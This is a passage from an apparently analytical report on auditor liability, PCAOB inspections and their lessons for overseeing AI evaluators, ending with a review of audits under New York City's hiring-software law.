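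Britain has allowed auditors to form limited liability partnerships since 2001 and to agree a cap on their liability with clients since 2008. The American securities regulator has resisted such agreements, and treats an auditor as no longer independent if the client has promised to protect it from the cost of the auditor's negligence.

### Fewer lawsuits in the federal courts

Several researchers compared American audits before and after the 1995 reform. Lennox and Li (2012) point out in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* that these studies had no comparison group of auditors unaffected by the reform. All the major American firms also became LLPs at about the same time, so any change in audits after 1995 could be due to the reform, the switch to LLPs, or something else.

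Honigsberg and colleagues studied federal class actions by shareholders from 1996 to mid-2016. Auditors paid something to settle 77% of the cases filed against them from 1996 to 1998, but only 38% of those filed from 2011 to 2013. Even a serious error in the accounts seldom led to a lawsuit against the auditor. Among 793 severe restatements at American companies from 2002 onwards, shareholders sued the auditor within a year in about 2% of cases, and the company's managers in about 10%.

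One cause of the decline was a 2011 Supreme Court decision, *Janus*. Before *Janus*, courts in two federal regions let investors sue an auditor that had substantially helped a client prepare false statements. Afterward, investors could sue only over statements the auditor itself had made, usually the audit opinion. Courts in several other regions already applied a similar rule, so Honigsberg and colleagues used those regions for comparison. They looked only at cases already under way when the Court ruled, because the decision could have changed the kinds of lawsuit investors filed later. In the two affected regions, judges became more likely to dismiss claims against auditors, and settlements shrank.

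That is good evidence that the ruling reduced L, though it comes from fewer than 60 cases. It doesn't show that audits got worse. Over the whole period, the usual signs of audit quality were mixed, with fewer severe restatements but more PCAOB disciplinary orders.

### More caution in stricter states

Comparisons between states show more clearly how auditors respond to liability. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that auditors were more likely to give distressed companies going-concern warnings in states where auditors faced greater liability. California sharply restricted lawsuits against auditors in 1992, and New Jersey did so in 1995. Warnings then became less common in both states relative to others, which suggests that liability itself had made auditors more cautious.

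If stricter liability leads auditors to issue more warnings, the warnings don't necessarily become more useful to readers. For example, 50 extra warnings per 1,000 distressed companies might include 20 for companies that later fail, which would make the absence of a warning more reassuring. But all 50 might go to companies that survive, in which case they would protect auditors from lawsuits without helping readers predict which companies will fail.

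The same problem affects accounting estimates. In *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, Gaver, Paterson and Pacini studied the reserves that American insurers set aside for future claims, using 3,107 observations from 1993 to 2004. They present evidence that auditors demanded more cautious figures in states with stricter liability. This matters because client pressure should do the most harm to estimates. But reserves that are too high are also wrong, even if they don't lead to lawsuits.

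Making the client more liable may work better. Some states had a rule that limited an auditor's ability to blame the client's negligence when outsiders sued. Temple University's *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* describes a study by Hyun Jong Park and colleagues of states that rejected this rule between 2000 and 2015, which shifted legal risk from auditors towards clients. Companies in those states paid higher audit fees and had fewer restatements. The researchers think companies demand better audits when they face more legal risk, which would mean that auditors did better work even though they bore less of the risk.

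### Protecting partners' personal wealth

In theory, organizing an audit firm as a limited liability partnership (LLP) could make its audits better or worse. Partners have less reason to check their colleagues' work, because they can no longer lose their homes over a colleague's mistake. But they have more reason to be careful themselves, since careful work now protects their wealth.

Lennox and Li tested this using 392,987 audits from 1999 to 2008 by 95 British audit firms, 38 of which became LLPs. They compared each of the 38 before and after it switched, using the firms that kept unlimited liability to control for other changes over time. The switch had no significant effect on how often auditors modified their opinions, on unusual accruals or on fees. The LLPs did not lose market share, so clients seem not to have minded the change.

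The firms did change which clients they took. The share of fees they earned from listed companies, which are more likely to attract lawsuits, rose by 2.7 percentage points, and their clients had more debt. Unlimited liability had apparently made firms avoid some risky clients without measurably improving their opinions. Liability may also raise audit fees. Listed companies paid about 68% more than comparable private ones, and companies in industries prone to lawsuits paid about 18% more, though some of that difference was for extra work.

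About 97% of these audits were of private companies, which few outsiders rely on, so the study is weaker evidence about the audits that matter most to investors. The LLPs' own assets also remained at risk, and so did the personal wealth of any negligent partner. Lennox and Li cite a Chinese study in which auditors with unlimited liability modified their opinions more often than limited companies did. A limited company protects even the partner at fault, which could explain the different result, although Chinese courts and regulators were also weaker. Lennox and Li's results give little support to the Audit Reform Lab's criticism that limited liability for British partners is one reason auditors lack scepticism.

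### Liability when only four large firms remain

Large audit firms have long argued that lawsuits could destroy them. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest accounting firm in the United States, went bankrupt in 1990 because of lawsuits. A 2006 study cited by Lennox and Li estimated that an award of €200–400 million could bring down one of the Big Four in Britain.

If one of the four largest audit firms collapsed, thousands of clients would have to choose among three firms at most. Judges and regulators know this, so they may avoid penalties that could destroy a firm, and a firm that expects such leniency has less to fear. On this view, the largest firms don't face unlimited liability in practice, so a cap would take little protection away from readers of audit opinions and would remove a small risk of a firm's collapse.

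Records of what auditors have paid make the danger from lawsuits look smaller. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, estimated in 2008 that lawsuits cost audit firms about 15% of their revenue. Honigsberg and colleagues identified $1.9 billion in class-action settlements from 2002 to 2015, about 1% of auditors' $179 billion in audit fees. Their figure leaves out legal costs, other kinds of lawsuit and some undisclosed settlements, so the true cost is above 1%.

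Talley used earlier settlements to estimate the chance that lawsuits against auditors would destroy one of the Big Four. The chance was usually well below 50% for a single year, but could exceed 50% over five years under some plausible assumptions. Talley warned that the projection assumed no change in the law or in auditors' behaviour. Settlements soon fell, and all four firms are still in business twenty years later.

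Penalties could also rise well above present levels without ruining an audit firm. After Wirecard, Germany fined EY and barred it from taking new listed clients for two years, and EY survived. Andersen collapsed after a criminal charge and the loss of its clients, not after an award of damages. Authorities can also punish the partners responsible, whose departure would not leave companies without an auditor. The risk of ruin is a reason to limit the very largest awards, but not those that auditors could afford.

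### Having an insurer hire the auditor

After the Enron scandal, the accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed that insurers, rather than the audited companies, choose and pay auditors. Each company would buy insurance that compensates its shareholders for losses caused by misstatements in its accounts, and would publish the premium and the amount of cover.

Suppose an insurer sees a 2% chance of having to pay $200 million, an expected cost of $4 million. If another $500,000 of audit work would halve that chance, it would cut the expected cost by $2 million, so the insurer would order the work, while a manager who wants a quiet audit would not. Investors would also learn more from the price of the insurance than from an audit opinion. Two companies might both get clean opinions, but if one pays $1 million for its cover and the other pays $5 million for the same amount, the insurer evidently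 trusts the first company's accounts more.

No country has adopted the proposal. Managers who like choosing their auditor have little reason to adopt it voluntarily, and American law makes a committee of the company's own directors responsible for hiring the auditor. Insurers would also have to accept a risk they have tried to avoid. Lennox and Li report that insurers became unwilling to cover Britain's largest audit firms in the 1990s, when a surge in claims made past losses a poor guide to future ones. Talley found that large audit firms had mostly insured themselves, often through insurance companies they owned.

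Talley's analysis suggests that very large claims were not frequent enough to make insurance impossible. More ordinary problems may have played a part. Insured people may take less care, and those with the most to hide are the keenest to buy insurance. Ronen's scheme would give the insurer control of the audit, which helps with both problems. But shareholders would then depend on an insurer that can save money by disputing their claims.

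### Legal protection in AI assurance

Little is known about who pays if an AI evaluator makes a mistake. Brundage and colleagues write that developers give evaluators access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see. These contracts could cap the evaluator's liability at its fee or require the developer to cover any damages. Either clause would leave L close to zero, and readers of the evaluator's report would not know about it.

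Brundage and colleagues also propose safe harbours, which are legal protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. A developer might sue an evaluator for probing a model without permission, and protection from such lawsuits makes honest testing easier. A reader might also sue an evaluator over a careless report, but protection from that kind of lawsuit reduces the penalty for careless reporting. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid a "liability gap" and would protect only auditors who follow established best practices.

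California considered protecting developers instead. In the earliest version of the bill tracked by CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury said certification under that draft could provide "legal protection and reputational advantage".

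An injured person normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would mainly have made the certificate strong evidence for the developer. This would have given developers a new reason to seek outside checks. But a lenient certifier's certificate would have carried just as much weight in court, so the cheapest way to get the legal benefit would have been to find a lenient certifier.

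Legislators removed the presumption when they rewrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2026, and its official summary does not mention the presumption. The law instead sets up a process for designating expert AI auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analyzes the bill as amended in June, quotes technology trade groups who wanted AI auditors to face legal consequences for negligence. The groups were opposing a companion bill, but the history of financial auditing supports their position on negligence, since financial auditors have never had the complete protection that a secret contract could give an evaluator.

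### Certificates linked to insurance

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The company behind it, the AI Underwriting Company, links certification with insurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the company and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offer AIUC-1 together with a SOC 2 examination of security controls. The package includes quarterly technical tests of the agents. Desai calls it promising but adds that better methods can't guarantee credible results. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so it stands to gain from demand for it.

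Quarterly tests reduce the risk that a customer relies on a report about an outdated system. An insurer that pays when an agent fails has a reason to want strict tests, much as in Ronen's proposal. But that reason applies only to losses its policy covers, and it is weaker if the developer still picks the tester. A company that sells both certificates and insurance may earn more by certifying a doubtful customer than it expects to lose on the policy.

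### Who could sue over a false safety report

Suppose an evaluator carelessly reports that a model can't help people carry out cyberattacks, and a criminal then uses it to shut down a hospital. The developer has a contract with the evaluator but wanted a favourable report, so it would probably sue only if it had to pay damages itself.

If the developer were listed on a stock exchange, its shareholders could sue the evaluator under Rule 10b-5, but they would have to show that the evaluator was at least reckless. Section 11 would be easier to use, because it covers experts named in share offering documents as well as accountants. An evaluator could avoid that risk by refusing to be named in them.

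A business that bought the model after reading the report might have a claim for negligence, if the evaluator knew that the developer would show the report to such customers. The hospital's claim is much weaker, because it may never have seen the report, and the Restatement's rule on false information protects people who relied on the information in their business dealings. Hospitals also have no equivalent of the share price that investors can say they relied on. The hospital could argue that the evaluator had taken on a duty to protect the public, and courts are generally more sympathetic to physical injury than to lost money, but the outcome would be uncertain. The people a safety report is mainly meant to protect may therefore have the weakest claim if it is wrong.

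### Paying for a catastrophe

Even a winning claimant can collect only what the evaluator and its insurer have. The auditors in Honigsberg and colleagues' study together paid about $3.6 billion in identifiable settlements over two decades. A single AI disaster could cost more than that, and a specialist evaluator is far smaller than a Big Four firm.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and an evaluator with $20 million in assets could halve that chance by spending another $1 million on tests. The tests would prevent an expected $5 million of harm, so they are worth doing. But the evaluator can't lose more than $20 million, so the tests reduce its expected loss by only $10,000. Raising the damages to $100 billion would not change that figure.

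Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer with more money would share the loss and might insist on better tests. British accountants already have to carry a minimum amount of insurance, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to require the developers they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks. In the example, though, an insurer would find the extra tests worth their cost only if it had promised to cover more than $2 billion.

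## Studies of inspection by a regulator

A lawsuit usually can't begin until someone has lost money, and even then outsiders may be unable to prove what the auditor did wrong. An inspector can read the auditor's files while the client is still healthy. Inspection therefore raises the chance that someone discovers a bad opinion, which is p in the reporting condition.

Before 2003, American audit firms inspected each other, usually once every three years, under a system the profession paid for. After the Enron scandal, Congress gave the job to the PCAOB, which gets most of its money from listed companies and answers to the securities regulator, the SEC.

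### How an inspection works

The PCAOB inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. In 2025 it inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits, according to *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a 2026 speech by PCAOB board member George Botic.

According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, and the audit firm has no say in the choice. Within each audit, they concentrate on complex or error-prone areas, reading the working papers for those areas and interviewing the audit team. If something still seems to be missing after they discuss it with the firm, they send a written comment form, and the firm can reply. The firm later has 30 days to challenge the draft inspection report with the board, and it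 can ask the SEC to review the final version.

Inspectors put the most serious findings about individual audits in Part I.A of their report. A Part I.A deficiency means that the auditor did not have enough evidence to support the opinion when signing it. Suppose a retailer reports $80 million of stock, and the auditor accepts the managers' spreadsheet without counting any stock. That would probably be a deficiency even if all the stock was there. Inspectors often can't tell whether it was, because they work only from the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, without access to its books or managers.

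A deficiency is therefore weak evidence that the accounts were wrong, but much better evidence that the auditor would have signed them even if they had been. An opinion signed under those conditions reassures readers without being good evidence that the accounts are right.

Parts I.B and I.C cover other breaches of the rules, including the rules on independence. The PCAOB publishes all of Part I but identifies each client only by a letter and, usually, its industry, so shareholders can't look up whether their company's audit was deficient.

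Part II contains criticisms of the audit firm's quality control, such as how it trains staff or decides which clients to accept. The firm has 12 months to fix these problems, and if the board is satisfied with the result, the criticisms stay private permanently. According to slides by PCAOB staff, the board has taken between four months and three years after that deadline to decide. The promise of secrecy gives firms a reason to improve, but readers learn about serious weaknesses late or not at all.

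### Deficiency rates

The usual measure of a firm's performance is the share of its inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The PCAOB reported that this share fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024 across all inspected firms. Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms* also gives figures for groups of firms.

| Firms | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections |
| --- | --- | --- |
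| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 26% | 20% |
| Six largest (Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton) | 34% | 26% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% |

In 2025 the Big Four's deficiency rate dropped to 8%. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG, compared with 33% for Grant Thornton and 34% for BDO. The PCAOB (2026) listed deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed. The PCAOB inspects audits of brokerage firms under a separate programme, and it found faults in 66% of those it chose to inspect in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

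These rates don't show how common deficient audits are overall, because inspectors choose mostly risky audits. Suppose 20 of a firm's 100 audits are risky, and 40% of the risky ones are deficient, compared with 10% of the others. The firm's true rate is 16%. If inspectors pick 15 risky audits and five others, they will find deficiencies in about a third of those 20. But they read only parts of each audit and may miss faults elsewhere. The rate can also change from year to year because inspectors choose different kinds of audit.

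### Whether inspections improve audits

All auditors of companies listed in the United States are supposed to face inspection, which makes it hard to find uninspected auditors for comparison. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found some among the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, because some governments did not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries.

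Lamoreaux found that auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely than those it couldn't to give going-concern opinions and to report serious weaknesses in their clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of profit manipulation. The two groups of auditors had not differed noticeably before inspections began, so the later difference probably doesn't just reflect the countries they worked in. The pattern was the same in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

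Inspections also seem to improve audits that the PCAOB has no authority over. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. Their audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than the threat of inspection alone could explain. Shroff, in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, compared companies of this kind with matched companies whose auditors had not been inspected. After the PCAOB published its report on an auditor, that auditor's clients raised more outside financing and invested more, possibly because lenders trusted their accounts more.

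DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, looked at what auditors changed after inspectors criticised them. They had two reasons to expect little improvement. Inspectors don't choose audits at random, so the faults they find may be unusual, and fixing them might not help the firm's other clients. Audit firms might also resist stricter testing, because clients that receive adverse opinions are more likely to dismiss their auditor.

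After inspectors reported more deficiencies in audits of internal controls, auditors gave more adverse opinions on clients' controls and charged higher fees. The extra adverse opinions went to clients whose controls warranted them, so auditors had not merely become more cautious. This is stronger evidence of better auditing than a rise in warnings alone, which auditors could issue to protect themselves, as in the studies of liability.

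Inspection may also drive weak auditors out of the market for auditing listed companies. In an earlier study (2011), DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 reforms. These auditors had worse records on quality than the small auditors that stayed, and their former clients became more likely to receive going-concern opinions from their new auditors. However, the reforms also raised auditors' costs in other ways, so inspection may not explain all of these departures.

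### Whether investors noticed

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether inspections made investors trust company accounts more. They measured how strongly share prices reacted when a company announced profits above or below analysts' forecasts. Investors who doubt the figures should react less to such a surprise. If a surprise of a given size used to raise the share price by 5% and now raises it by 6%, the response is 20% stronger.

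The PCAOB began inspecting different auditors at different times. It did limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003, began full inspections of the larger firms in 2004, and first inspected small firms over the next three years. Gipper and colleagues compared clients of the large firms with foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. They also compared clients of small auditors that had been inspected with clients of small auditors still awaiting their first inspection.

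For clients of the large firms, the response to profit surprises became almost 20% stronger relative to the foreign companies. The response also increased significantly for clients of small auditors as inspections reached those auditors. The second comparison is especially useful because it involves only American companies and because most other parts of the 2002 reforms took effect at different times.

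Gipper and colleagues considered other explanations, including new rules on internal controls that could have made accounts more credible, and the possibility that Arthur Andersen's former clients had worked hardest to win back investors. The effect was even stronger at companies exempt from the main internal-control rule, and the increase was not concentrated among former Andersen clients. Two of the three researchers had worked with the PCAOB, one as a research fellow and one as an economic adviser, but the PCAOB did not fund the study.

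The study measures what investors believed, not whether the accounts were more accurate. Investors might react in the same way to inspections that reassured them without improving audits. Taken together with the studies of auditors' behaviour, the result makes it likely that audits did improve. Gipper and colleagues did not weigh this benefit against the cost of inspections.

### Why inspections might work

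Botic argues that much of the benefit of inspection comes from auditors knowing that an inspector might choose their work. In the PCAOB's *Looking to the Future*, a May 2026 speech, he said many audit firms threaten partners with a financial penalty for an inspection finding. In the economic models, a partner who gives in to a client keeps the income while the rest of the firm bears most of the risk, and those penalties help with that problem. As a former head of inspections, Botic has an interest in this view, and he concedes it may be impossible to separate the effect of the threat from everything else.

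Inspection also makes lawsuits more effective. *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (University of Kansas, 2020) describes research showing that published deficiencies lead to more lawsuits against auditors. If a client goes bankrupt, lawyers can cite the inspection report as a sign that the auditor had broken standards before. Inspection therefore raises L, the penalty for a bad opinion, as well as p.

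### Whether findings matter to readers

Critics often complain that inspections mainly produce paperwork. Because inspectors judge an audit largely from its files, an auditor can be tempted to spend time recording work instead of thinking about the client. Michael Power's argument that organisations make themselves easy to audit also applies to audit firms. Auditors also told the PCAOB that anxious partners do more testing than an audit needs.

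Botic takes the last complaint as evidence that inspections change how partners behave. That is reasonable, but extra effort is useful only if it goes into the right tests. The results on internal-control audits suggest that at least some of it does. Better records also have some value because they let a second partner check the reasoning, although an auditor can invent them, as BF Borgers did.

In another objection from the audit industry, the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led the company to restate its accounts. The PCAOB reviewed more than 880 audits that year, so the 312 evidently leave out most of them, and they are probably the audits done by the six largest firms. Those firms' deficiency rates imply that about 40 of the 312 audits lacked enough evidence, so at most about one in 40 deficient audits led to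 a restatement.

So few restatements would be a poor result if the PCAOB were trying to find wrong accounts. But most companies' accounts are roughly right whether or not the auditor does the work, so an auditor who skips a test will usually still give the right opinion. After a finding, the auditor may do the missing work and confirm that the original opinion was correct. The low number of restatements is a good reason not to panic over a deficiency, but opinions that lack support are still unacceptable because readers pay for an audit to protect them in the few cases where the accounts are wrong.

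A restatement also requires someone to find and admit the error. Since inspectors don't see the companies' books, some of the 312 companies may have errors in their accounts that nobody has found.

### The leaked lists at KPMG

An audit firm that knows which files inspectors will open can get a better report without improving its other audits. KPMG did badly in inspections in the early 2010s and then hired former PCAOB employees. Between 2015 and 2017, senior people at the firm obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Staff reviewed some of those audits again and changed working papers after KPMG had signed the opinions. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to settle an SEC case over the lists and over cheating on internal training exams.

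The case supports Botic's claim that firms care about findings, since KPMG would hardly have taken such a risk otherwise. But it also shows that firms may care more about avoiding findings than about the quality of their audits.

Other firms may be able to guess part of the list legally. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* (Aobdia, Li and colleagues, 2025) used records of which company filings PCAOB computers opened on the SEC's website from 2007 to 2016. Visits to a company's filings rose sharply when inspectors were examining its audit, and this pattern also held for a list of KPMG audits inspected in 2016. George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025) reports that a model using only public information came close to predicting which Big Four audits attracted the PCAOB's attention.

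Audit firms have this public information and know much more about their clients. A partner who expects the PCAOB to inspect the audit of one client may put the best staff there and leave a less conspicuous client with a weaker team. The PCAOB limits this problem by choosing some audits at random, but outsiders don't know how many. Choosing more at random would spread the threat of inspection more evenly, but it would mean fewer inspections where the risk is highest.

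### Better audits or softer inspectors

The improvement in the Big Four's 2025 results may be due more to changes in the inspectors than in the auditors, argues George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). If the improvement from 2023 to 2024 had continued at the same pace, the Big Four's deficiency rate would have been 14% in 2025, not 8%. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Kramer puts the probability that EY's latest drop was due to chance at 1 in 6,000.

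Kramer also noticed that the four firms' reports all had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. He suspects that one or more of the firms persuaded the PCAOB's board, or less likely the SEC, to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed. The board's new chair is a retired EY auditor and the SEC's chief accountant is a former EY partner, so Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of any decisions about EY.

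He admits he is speculating about a confidential process. The calculation rules out luck, but it does not rule out a real improvement or a change in which audits the inspectors chose. Deficiencies were already falling before the new board arrived. BDO and Grant Thornton must also have improved in 2025, because their 2024 deficiency rate was high enough to pull the six-firm average well above the Big Four's. Special treatment for the Big Four would not explain that improvement, but more lenient inspections of all firms would.

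The PCAOB could help settle the question by publishing how many proposed findings the board removed, without naming any clients. Kramer suggests that, for now, directors on companies' audit committees ask their auditors for the draft findings, which auditors are allowed to share with them. Congress could also demand the records, but ordinary investors can't use either route.

### The PCAOB in 2026

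The PCAOB still has its legal powers. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The law still requires the board to review individual audits it selects and each firm's quality control.

The SEC has replaced every PCAOB board member except Botic. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that such turnover is not new when an administration changes. The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, and the chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive.

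Disciplinary cases have become rarer. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counted 28 completed cases about audits in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and only five in the rest of the year. Some of the difference could be because the old leadership finished cases before it left. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the PCAOB planned to close the office that speaks for investors. In November, however, the PCAOB created five specialist units to investigate misconduct, according to *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026).

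The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspections to concentrate more on firms' systems of quality control. The argument is that a flaw in the system can affect hundreds of audits, while a review of one audit may uncover only one team's mistake. In discussion slides from the summer, PCAOB staff suggested reviewing 10 to 25 audits a year at a large firm with lower risks and 25 to 60 at one with higher risks, plus some chosen for particular reasons. In 2025, inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each Big Four firm.

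The board has not adopted these numbers, and Logothetis said in April that inspectors could end up reviewing more audits than before, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). If they review fewer, partners will have less reason to worry about any one audit. Botic therefore wants the PCAOB to find out, before it cuts back on individual reviews, whether they have been the main cause of better audits. The studies can't settle that because they tested the inspection programme as a whole.

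According to the slides, inspectors might also rely more on lower-risk firms' own checks, with some retesting by the inspectors. *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026) reported a proposal to drop a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. Together, these changes would leave readers depending more on audit firms' evaluations of themselves.

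The staff would also replace Parts I.A, I.B and I.C with a severity scale whose worst category is "audit failure". Some findings that now count as Part I.A deficiencies would fall into a milder category. The new labels might be clearer, but the headline rate could drop without any change in the audits, and nobody could compare it directly with the rates from earlier years.

### What an inspector of AI auditors would need

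An inspector of AI auditors would need to read their working papers. For a model test, these would include the exact version tested, the requests and settings used, the model's full answers and the scores. The evaluator should also keep the tests it tried and dropped, its drafts of the report, and the developer's comments on them. Investigators learned about pressure at Andersen and TÜV SÜD from internal e-mails, and a file containing only the final results would not show such pressure. Some records may be on the developer's computers or covered by a confidentiality agreement, so the inspector would need a legal right to see them.

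The inspector would also need criteria for judging whether the evidence was good enough. Suppose an evaluator spends 40 hours trying to get around a model's safeguards, fails, and reports that the safeguards are strong. If no standard specifies how much time, skill and access such a test requires, the inspector can confirm that the evaluator did the 40 hours but can't judge whether they supported the conclusion. Inspectors of financial audits can identify a Part I.A deficiency because auditing standards specify what evidence auditors need.

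The evaluator must not know in advance which work the inspector will examine. The PCAOB has hundreds of audits to choose from at the largest firms, but an AI evaluator may write only a few reports a year. An inspector could instead look at every report and keep secret which tests it will examine in detail. The evaluator would hand over a locked copy of all its files before learning which tests were chosen, which would prevent it from changing them afterwards as KPMG did.

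An AI inspector who repeated an evaluator's tests could learn whether the conclusion was wrong as well as poorly supported, which PCAOB inspectors usually can't. The backchecks in Gujarat repeated pollution readings for the same purpose. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model refused all 500 dangerous requests, when it actually answers 5% of them. An inspector who repeats 60 of the requests, chosen at random, has about a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. Developers would have to keep the tested version of the model and give the inspector secure access to it. The inspector should also run new tests, since repeating the evaluator's tests can't reveal a danger that the evaluator never looked for.

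Independent inspectors would be hard to find because most people who understand these tests work for developers or evaluators. Some of those who become inspectors will want to return to such jobs. KPMG got its lists through people who had moved from the PCAOB, so an AI inspectorate would need to end departing staff's access to its records at once and make them wait before joining an organisation they had inspected. It would also need secure funding. The PCAOB's leadership changed and its budget shrank in 2025 and 2026, even though it kept its legal powers. An agency that inspected only a handful of AI evaluators would have fewer allies to defend it.

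## AI audits and outside evaluations carried out so far

New York City was the first place to make companies publish outside audits of commercial AI systems. Its law covers hiring software, and researchers and a government auditor have both studied the results. The European Union has since required yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and a few organisations have tested the most capable AI models for their developers. Researchers can't yet check these audits against a record of later failures, as they can check financial audits against bankruptcies and restatements, but some problems familiar from accounting have already appeared.

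### Hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers in the city that rely heavily on software to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. An independent auditor must check the software every year for bias by sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor's main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

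For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers a few months after New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software took effect. They found published audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, but couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether it meets those conditions, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no published audit may not use such software, may think its software is exempt, or may have seen the audit results and kept them private.

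Employers have a reason to hide a bad result. The study puts the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that drew on a published audit could cost much more. Nearly all the impact ratios the students found were above 0.8. This may be because the software was fair, or because employers with worse results didn't publish them, just as bond issuers in the economic models publish only their good ratings.

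Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to November 2024. They found 116, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

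In this larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the students' finding, because an audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted in the 53%.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose another 40 applicants in the example above hadn't stated their sex. If all 40 were women and the software rejected them all, the true ratio for women would be 0.64 instead of 0.9. Gerchick and colleagues did this worst-case calculation wherever an audit disclosed how many applicants had been left out, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

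A few audits could hardly have revealed bias. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and at least one audit used scores from a random-number generator. Random scores will usually look fair whether or not the software is, so such an audit offers reassurance without evidence that the software is fair. Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Audits published by JetBlue, Pfizer and others seem to contain results from the same analysis, and readers can't tell how much of the data came from each employer.

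One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

### The city's checks on the audits

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

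If all 17 were real, the department had caught about 6% of them. A careless auditor had little reason to fear exposure, the chance of which is p in the reporting condition. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so it could have caught more without any new powers.

The department also relied on complaints to find violations, but job applicants seldom know whether an employer's software falls under the law, and complaints were often misdirected. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to ask about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

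The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and plans to interview employers and see demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt advise employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit if more employers bought them.

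### Online platforms in the European Union

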